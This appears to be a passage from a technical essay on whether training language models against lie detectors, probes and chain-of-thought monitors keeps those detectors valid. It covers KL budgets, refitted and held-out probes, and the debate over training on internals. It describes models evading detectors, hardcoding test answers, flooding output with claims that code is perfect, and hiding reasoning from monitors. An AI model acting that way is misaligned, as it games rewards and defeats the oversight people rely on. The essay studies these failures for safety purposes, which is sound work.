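The bound fails if extreme errors are too common. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a large value t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if a quantity has a heavy-tailed distribution, a policy can raise its average by any amount with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

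Their construction makes extreme values slightly more likely. Suppose an error exceeds t with probability 1/t². Raising the frequency of errors above 1,000 from one in a million answers to 0.5% increases the average error by at least 5, with a KL divergence of less than 0.04 nats. Making errors above one million occur in 0.0005% of answers also increases the average by at least 5, but with a KL divergence of only about 0.00007 nats. If the errors were normally distributed with standard deviation 1, an increase of 5 would require at least 12.5 nats.

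Kwa and colleagues call the result catastrophic Goodhart, after the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They prove that a policy can earn an enormous reward while its true quality stays at the level of the original model, though training may not find such a policy. They also prove that a KL penalty leads to good outcomes if the error and the true quality are independent, both have light tails, and quality has no upper limit. They doubt that the independence holds in practice.

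Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models give heavy-tailed scores by scoring thousands of random texts and 16,000 texts written by a Llama model. The scores mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for texts that one reward model overrated, but the language model was extremely unlikely to write the ones they found. Producing the best of them in 1% of answers would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

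A probe's score after the sigmoid is between 0 and 1, so errors in that score can't be heavy-tailed. A developer who optimizes the raw sum w·h + b loses this protection. Even if the score is bounded, the harm from lying may be heavy-tailed. One false claim about a safety test could do more damage than thousands of false claims about trivia, and a KL budget would then be a poor predictor of average harm.

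Heavy tails cause the same trouble in choosing among runs. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) give an example in which the chooser usually picks at random but occasionally takes the option with the largest error. As the number of options grows, the chooser deliberately takes that option less often, so the mutual information stays bounded. The average error still grows without limit, because the largest error grows faster than the chance of picking it falls. *Dependence Measures Bounding the Exploration Bias for General Measurements* (2016) likewise argues that errors with different tails call for different measures of dependence.

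Best-of-n is safer than you would expect from its KL divergence alone, because it can make any output at most n times as likely. Zhang and colleagues show that if the chance of an error above t falls like e^(−t^θ), the average error under best-of-n grows no faster than (log n)^(1/θ). Going from 10 to 1,000 draws triples log n, which multiplies (log n)^(1/θ) by 1.7 when θ = 2, as for normal errors. When θ = 1/2, the factor is 9, so the average error can grow much more but stays finite.

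### Equal KL with unequal damage

Even with light tails, two policies at the same KL divergence can differ greatly in how often they fool the detector. Best-of-10 uses 1.40 nats and makes evasive lies that were 0.1% of answers at most 1% of them. Now consider a policy that makes only those lies more common and leaves the relative frequencies of all other answers unchanged. If it raises their share from p to a, its KL divergence is

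a·log(a/p) + (1 − a)·log((1 − a)/(1 − p)).

With p = 0.001, this equals 1.40 nats when a is about 29%. No policy at that KL divergence can reach a higher share.

| KL divergence (nats) | Number of draws in best-of-n | Evasive lies under best-of-n | Evasive lies under a policy aimed at them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.81 | 5 | 0.5% | 19% |
| 1.40 | 10 | 1.0% | 29% |
| 3.62 | 100 | 9.5% | 62% |
| 5.91 | 1,000 | 63% | 90% |

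The aimed policy reaches 1% with a KL divergence of only 0.014 nats, a hundredth of best-of-10's. Most of best-of-10's KL divergence comes from removing ordinary lies and from favoring truths that score slightly higher than other truths.

Reinforcement learning can come close to the aimed policy. In the idealized run from the section on reward pressure, 16% of answers were evasive lies after 50 steps. The KL divergence was then 0.84 nats, about the same as for best-of-5, which returns evasive lies 0.5% of the time. The difference shrinks once evasive lies make up most answers. After 100 steps, their share is 96% and the KL divergence is 6.5 nats, while best-of-n needs 7.1 nats to reach the same share.

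Gao and colleagues found the opposite order: reinforcement learning needed more KL divergence than best-of-n to do the same damage. The idealized run changes only what the reward favors, while real training also changes style and wording. Which method does more damage per nat therefore depends on how much of the shift in outputs is towards answers that fool the detector, which KL divergence doesn't measure.

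### Maximum ratio and chi-squared divergence

Stricter measures can distinguish best-of-10 from the aimed policy. Two of them use the ratio of each answer's probability after optimization to its probability before. The maximum ratio is the largest such ratio over all answers. Chi-squared divergence is the average squared ratio over ordinary answers, minus 1. Mroueh shows that for best-of-n, chi-squared divergence is at most (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), or roughly n/2 when n is large.

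| Measure | Best-of-10 | Aimed policy | Most evasive lies that best-of-10's value allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 1.40 nats | 1.40 nats | 29% |
| Chi-squared divergence | 4.3 | 84 | 6.6% |
| Maximum ratio | 10 | 290 | 1.0% |

Each measure also gives its own bound on errors. The average error can rise by at most the square root of the chi-squared divergence times the ordinary standard deviation of the error. This bound requires a finite variance but not a sub-Gaussian scale. If errors are never negative, their average can grow by at most a factor equal to the maximum ratio, and this bound requires only a finite average.

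All three measures belong to the family of Rényi divergences, which Zhang and colleagues use in place of KL divergence when tails are heavy. Each divergence in the family has an order, and higher orders give more weight to large ratios. KL divergence has order 1. The order-2 divergence is the logarithm of one plus the chi-squared divergence, and the infinite-order divergence is the logarithm of the maximum ratio. In nats, the three values are 1.40, 1.66 and 2.30 for best-of-10, and 1.40, 4.44 and 5.67 for the aimed policy.

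A quantilizer, such as the rule of keeping the first answer that passes, raises the probability of every answer it might return by the same factor, so all the divergences in the family have the same value. Bits of selection and KL divergence are then the same quantity in different units. For other uses of a detector, a limit on one doesn't determine the other.

The choice of measure also changes which policy is best under a given budget. With a KL budget, the best policy for a score r multiplies each answer's probability by a factor proportional to e^(r/λ), where λ depends on the budget, so one answer with an extreme score can receive most of the probability. With a chi-squared budget, the factor is proportional to how far the score exceeds a cutoff, so it grows only linearly with the score, and answers below the cutoff get zero probability.

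With selection, the developer knows the maximum ratio in advance, but after training nobody can compute it over all possible answers. The developer can instead sample answers from the trained model and compare their probabilities under that model and the original. The average logarithm of the ratio estimates KL divergence, and the largest observed ratio is a lower bound on the maximum. Neither measurement distinguishes a lie that evades the detector from a harmless new greeting, so the developer still has to read the answers whose probability rose most.

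### What output KL misses in a live detector

Every bound and law so far assumes that the same text always gets the same score, which isn't true of a live detector. The rise in a live detector's average error has two parts:

The total change in error is the change in error on the new answers when the new activations replace the original ones, plus the change in the original detector's error from the old answers to the new.

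KL divergence between the models' answers bounds only the second part of the damage. In the toy example of backpropagation, the KL divergence was zero and all of the damage came from the first part, so no KL budget, however small, would have prevented it.

Measuring KL divergence over text and activations together doesn't solve this. The text and the weights fully determine a model's activations. If training shifts those activations even slightly, the original and trained models never produce the same pair of text and activations, and the KL divergence is infinite. The measure can't distinguish a harmless shift from one that disables the probe. It is more useful to run the same answers through both models, as Wong and colleagues did, and measure how far the probe's score has moved.

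The experiments in the earlier sections give only indirect evidence about how well any of these units works for truth detectors. They vary the number of draws, the number of updates or the strength of a penalty, but none compares selection, reward pressure and gradient pressure on the same detector using a common KL scale. FAR.AI's scaling study comes closest to holding KL divergence fixed. Its models that ended equally far from their references still differed widely in undetected deception, partly because some were more deceptive to begin with. A direct test would apply all three kinds of pressure to one detector, stop each at several KL values, label the resulting answers independently, and score them with both the original and the new activations.

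## Keeping a detector valid after it has been used

After a developer uses a detector to select or train models, the detector may no longer be as accurate as it was before. Some safeguards make it harder for a model to get past the detector, and others provide a second check on the finished model.

### Frozen copies and refitted probes

When answers are scored through a frozen copy of the original model, changes in the trained model's own activations can't lower a score. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026) reports that this method kept working through billions of tokens of reinforcement learning in the company's hallucination work. The trained model can still change its wording, which is how Wong and colleagues' models first got hacks past the probe.

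A frozen copy also contains only the information the model had when it was copied. Suppose later training gives the model information about a security flaw in a function, and the model then outputs a claim that the function is safe. The copy lacks that information, so it may process the claim as it would an honest one.

Nanda, in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, expects that a developer who trained a model against a frozen probe can probably fit a new, working probe to the current model afterwards. He worries more about refitting during training, for example every 100 steps, although he thinks this would make the training more effective. Training against each new probe penalizes the model's latest way of representing the property, so the model may end up representing it in a form that probes can't easily read.

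One commenter objected that if a model has shifted its representation once and a new linear probe could still find it, the natural guess is that a new linear probe could also find it after the next shift. Nanda answered that repeatedly refitting the probe puts much more pressure on the representation and will eventually make it impossible to probe.

The evidence so far favors the commenter, at least for short runs. After Libon and colleagues trained models against continually refitted harmfulness probes, new linear probes still separated harmful from harmless answers with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 on the two original models. Linear probes still worked even after training against nonlinear probes, which might have left a signal that only nonlinear probes could read. Libon and colleagues leave open whether this would hold under stronger optimization, and Fel and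 colleagues' small simulated network did lose its linear signal when they blocked new directions often enough.

Refitting also depends on the labelled examples. Libon and colleagues used the same texts for every refit, so each new probe learned where the model now represents the violations in those texts, but it had no examples of new ones.

### Stricter thresholds and an honest reference model

A stricter threshold catches more lies but causes more false alarms. With Wong and colleagues' general probe (51% of hacks caught, 10% of other answers flagged) and a penalty equal to the reward, honest attempts earned more on average than hacks only if the model could solve about 59% of the problems. If the scores of hacks and of other answers follow normal distributions with the same spread, the threshold that minimizes this required solve rate would catch 74% of hacks and flag 26% of other answers,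 but would lower the rate only to 51%. A threshold that caught 95% of hacks would flag 63% of other answers and raise the required rate to 68%. The model initially solved about 20% of the problems, so at that penalty no threshold would have made honest attempts earn more than hacks.

With a KL penalty of strength β, fully optimized training multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by a factor proportional to e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward. Suppose the reference model tells the truth 80% of the time, and the rewards are again 1 for a truth, 2 for an undetected lie and −1 for a detected one. The table shows how often the trained model would tell evasive lies.

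| β | Reference tells one evasive lie per thousand answers | Reference tells one per million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9% | 0.001% |
| 0.15 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 96% | 2.7% |

The result changes so sharply with β that a developer could easily set β too low. A more honest reference gives more room for error, but only if it tells fewer of the lies that the detector misses, which the developer can't check with the detector. The penalty also doesn't protect a live detector against shifts in the activations.

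### Why a held-out detector needs different errors

These safeguards can reduce evasion, but they don't show how much remains. As *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* points out, a model trained to look good on a measure will mostly look good on it even if the model is misaligned. A held-out detector, one not used for selection or training, can add information only about lies that it catches and the first detector misses.

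Suppose each of two detectors misses 5% of ordinary lies, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses. Of the lies that pass the first detector, the second misses a share of 0.05 + 0.95ρ. This share rises from 5% when the misses are independent (ρ = 0) to 100% when both detectors miss the same lies (ρ = 1).

| Correlation between misses | Lies passing the first detector that the second also misses |
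|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 14.5% |
| 0.3 | 33.5% |
| 0.5 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 100% |

If training leaves only lies that the first detector misses, and the two detectors' misses have a correlation of 0.5, the second detector's true positive rate falls from 95% to 47.5%. This happens even though nobody has optimized against the second detector and it still catches 95% of ordinary lies. Testing the two detectors separately before training wouldn't reveal the problem. The developer would need to collect lies that the first detector misses, label them by other means, and run the second detector on them.

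Two probes fitted to different data at different layers can still make the same errors. If both respond to an instruction to deceive, as Kumar's probes seem to, both may miss a lie the model tells without such an instruction.

Apart from any blind spots the detectors already share, training can lead a model to write in new ways that confuse several of them at once, even if their misses were nearly independent at the start. Measuring this requires an experiment in which the model trains against one of the detectors.

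### Combining detectors into a panel

A developer could combine several detectors, hoping that each catches what the others miss. The best recent evidence comes from models that look for deliberately planted flaws in code, so it applies to truth detectors only in general terms. Koran and colleagues (2026) built twelve monitors from one small model by varying its prompts and fine-tuning. They found that 94.6% of their diverse five-monitor panels beat a single call to a larger model at about the same cost.

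In *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity*, Jha (2026) tested 24 monitors from nine families of open models, scoring them by AUROC limited to false positive rates of up to 10%. Better monitors agreed more with one another (rank correlation 0.84) because they found the same real flaws. Weak monitors disagreed mostly because they made different mistakes, so low agreement is a poor guide to which monitors to combine.

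Jha split the agreement between two monitors into a part due to flaws that are easy for everyone to spot and a part due to shared errors. Pairs with more of the first kind of agreement tended to gain less from being combined, and pairs with more of the second tended to gain more (rank correlations of −0.25 and +0.26), so total agreement had almost no correlation with the gain (+0.05). Combining monitors from different model families brought no measurable benefit. On new data, the best single monitor scored 0.733, and the best panel of three chosen by skill and low agreement scored 0.723.

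The two studies conflict less than they seem to because they use different baselines. Koran and colleagues compared panels to an outside monitor, whereas Jha compared each panel to its own best member. When Jha compared a panel of differently prompted copies of one model to an ordinary copy, the panel did 52% better, but a single copy with the best prompt did as well as the panel.

Neither study trained a model against the panel. A developer who trains against the panel has used every detector in it, and still needs one from outside the panel for the final check.

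### Training against one detector and testing the rest

One proposal for measuring how detectors fail together starts with a set of models that have known misbehaviors and several methods for detecting them. The researcher trains a model against one method, then measures how much less the model misbehaves and how much worse the other methods have become at detecting the misbehavior that remains. Counting only the remaining misbehavior keeps a detector from looking worse just because the model has improved and there is less to flag. Repeating the test with each method in turn shows which pairs fail together.

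*Held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained* (2026), from the research group Aether, reports an experiment close to this. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on programming problems that it could pass by hardcoding the answer to a visible test. They subtracted a penalty from the reward based on one detector's suspicion score and tracked six detectors. Four were language-model monitors. A weaker model (AUROC 0.90) and a stronger one (0.99) each had a version that read only Qwen's answer and one that also read its written reasoning. The other two were probes on a frozen copy of Qwen, so any loss in their accuracy had to come from changes in the text.

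Most detectors got slightly worse even in control runs with no penalty. Training against a probe weakened all the language-model monitors by more than that, and perhaps by more than it weakened the other probe, though the margins of error were wide. Training against a weak language-model monitor also seemed to weaken the probes. Training against a strong monitor seemed to make most of the other detectors better at telling hacks from honest code.

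A held-out detector often gave the hacks lower scores than before, but still scored them above honest code. In such cases, a new threshold can restore much of the detector's value. The developer can set it without examples of lies by choosing what share of the trained model's honest answers to flag, but this requires knowing which answers are honest.

A new threshold can't fix every case. In one run against a weak monitor, the model learned to claim hundreds of times that its code was perfect. This fooled the weak monitors. The strong monitor that read the reasoning began to rate correct code, which came with the same claims, as more suspicious, and its AUROC fell from 0.996 to 0.810. The probes ended up rating everything as suspicious and could no longer separate hacks from honest code at all.

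Aether's researchers trained one model in one environment a few dozen times, and they advise against relying on any single correlation. They couldn't have predicted whether training against a language model would help or harm the probes. They recommend treating a detector as held out only if there is some evidence or theory that training won't damage it.

They also found that detectors usually got worse gradually, so a few checks during training could catch the problem before the end. But if the developer adjusts the training whenever a check looks bad, the held-out detector becomes part of the selection pressure.

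### The dispute over training on internals

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, argued against training on a model's internals in *AGI Ruin* (2022), because optimizing against a detector of unaligned thoughts produces partly more aligned thoughts and partly unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, made this into a rule in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025). Developers should train only on the final output, never on how the model produced it or on the tools for analyzing that process, because otherwise the tools stop working where developers most need them.

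Nanda replies that all training optimizes some stand-in for good behavior. Developers already train on outputs, which can also be deceptive, and he sees no fundamental reason to treat internals differently before anyone has measured the effects. A commenter added that a traditional reward model is close to a probe on a network's last layer, and that using such models doesn't seem to have ruined interpretability. However, a reward model usually processes the answer with its own weights, so it resembles a frozen-copy detector, and experience with it provides little evidence about live detectors.

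Another critic, Bronson Schoen, answered in a comment that *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes. He argues that after training on a model's outputs, a developer can still check its written reasoning and then its internals, but after training on internals, a lack of visible misbehavior may only mean that the model now hides it there. He also expects companies to adopt any useful method unless someone has already shown that it causes models to hide misbehavior, which he considers the wrong burden of proof.

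Nanda responds that there are several ways to check a model's internals. If linear probes fail, nonlinear ones may still work, and so may activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. He also doubts that developers have much to lose yet, because he doesn't trust any existing lie detector. That second argument will weaken as detectors improve.

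Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, proposes allowing some training on internals if developers keep at least one test of what the model is really thinking and, as Aether's post quotes him, do not "train on anything remotely similar to it either". Aether's results make this condition harder to meet than it sounds. A probe and a language model that reads text look very different, but training against one sometimes weakened the other.

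In *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes accepts that Yudkowsky's and Mowshowitz's argument applies to language models, unless interpretability becomes good enough to detect every bad thought. He defends a different design, modeled on the human brain. People feel compassion when they merely believe that a distant friend is suffering, so something in the brain must read beliefs and turn them into reward. In Byrnes's account, this reward changes what people want, while prediction errors change what they believe. The reward therefore doesn't directly reshape the beliefs that trigger it. A language model lacks this separation because the same weights hold both its beliefs and its wants.

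Byrnes later corrected part of this argument. Suppose the system already has two plans for deceiving, one that triggers the detector and one that doesn't. The reward won't create the second plan, but if the system happens to try it, the reward makes it more likely next time. A plan that only partly evades the detector could also lead step by step to one that fully evades it. The separation therefore doesn't remove the weakness that reinforcement learning has with a frozen-copy detector. One commenter suggested imitating the separation in language models by letting the reward change only the weights responsible for desires, though nobody knows whether such weights exist.

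Others argue that the harm from training on a probe depends on how shallow the probed feature is. If the model can disguise or drop the feature without disturbing its own reasoning, training will remove the feature but the model will still lie. A model that needs the feature in order to deceive can't hide it from the detector without losing the ability to deceive. This matches the earlier distinction between a probe that reads an incidental cue and one that reads part of the process that produces the lie. It is hard to tell which kind of feature a probe has found, so supporters of this view ask anyone who trains on a probe to explain why its feature should be harder to change than the behavior, which they expect most people can't do.

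Nanda points out that evading the detector only has to be harder than behaving well, because gradient descent tends to take the easiest route. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* discusses a paper by Kaufmann and colleagues that tests a similar idea on models' written reasoning. They found that the reasoning became harder to monitor when the reward for it conflicted with the reward for the answer. Wong and colleagues' coding task created a similar conflict by rewarding the hacks that the detector penalized.

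### What developers said they did in 2026

Goodfire openly develops ways to use interpretability in training. Its main principle is to avoid working against what the model learns from the data. For example, a model trained on mathematics written in pirate slang learns both the mathematics and the slang. Goodfire says that removing the "pirate" direction from each update fails, because the model learns to represent the slang another way. The company wants to identify what the model would learn from each example and let the developer choose which parts it learns.

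Goodfire suggests keeping the test valid by training with one set of interpretability tools and testing with another. The training tools have to use little compute because they run constantly, but a final test can use slower and more thorough ones, such as activation oracles. Goodfire concedes that the tools may share assumptions about how models represent information, which limits how different their errors can be. It calls all such solutions hypothetical and says they would need extensive testing before anyone used them to train a frontier model.

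Nanda works at Google DeepMind, but his post gives only his own view. In February 2026 he expected no frontier developer to train on internals soon, because changing their training systems would be too much trouble. When a commenter asked why a developer couldn't simply add a probe's score to the reward, Nanda conceded that this would be only fairly annoying. A commenter replied that they could make the changes in a few days at most. Nanda also noted that Anthropic had recently begun to mention interpretability in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, but he judged that the company's safety conclusions didn't yet depend on interpretability.

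The clearest industry policies concern chains of thought, the reasoning that models write before they answer. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends that developers, all else equal, avoid training this reasoning to "look nice". OpenAI showed in 2025 that penalizing bad reasoning can teach a model to hide it, and proposed that monitors used in training see only the output. These policies apply to truth detectors only by analogy, and OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* lists activations and chains of thought as separate things a monitor can read.

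According to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), the usual design of language models forces any sufficiently long series of reasoning steps to pass through the written chain of thought. A probe has no similar protection, because nothing forces a model to represent lies along the direction the probe reads. But a simple lie needs little reasoning and may leave no trace in the text, and the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that monitoring the text misses harms of this kind. A developer can fit a new probe if the activations shift, but no monitor that reads only text can recover reasoning that the model no longer writes down.

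*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* found that a model's reasoning can become misleading even when the monitor used in training sees only its answers. A model that learns to write safe-looking answers may come to write safe-looking reasoning as well. And because the answer follows from the reasoning, safe-looking reasoning can make a well-rewarded answer more likely, so training reinforces both. A truth detector could lose accuracy in similar ways, even if the developer keeps it out of the reward.

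Developers have also accidentally exposed chains of thought to the training signal. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes two technical errors. One exposed a small number of Claude Opus 4.6's chains of thought, and the other affected both Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time. The earlier Opus 4 was also affected, but the cause seems to have been unclear priorities rather than a technical error.

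OpenAI investigated a similar problem after accidentally grading chains of thought during RL. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that the affected grader scored 1.5% of the training episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking. In the review's hypothetical case, the model mentions a misaligned goal in one of every thousand of those episodes, and the grader lowers the reward each time. Even with so few episodes penalized, the model could learn to stop mentioning the goal, while its average monitorability score stayed the same. OpenAI staff told the reviewer that they thought this unlikely, but couldn't share their reasons. A held-out truth detector could likewise keep its average AUROC after training and still miss the few lies that a developer most needs to find.
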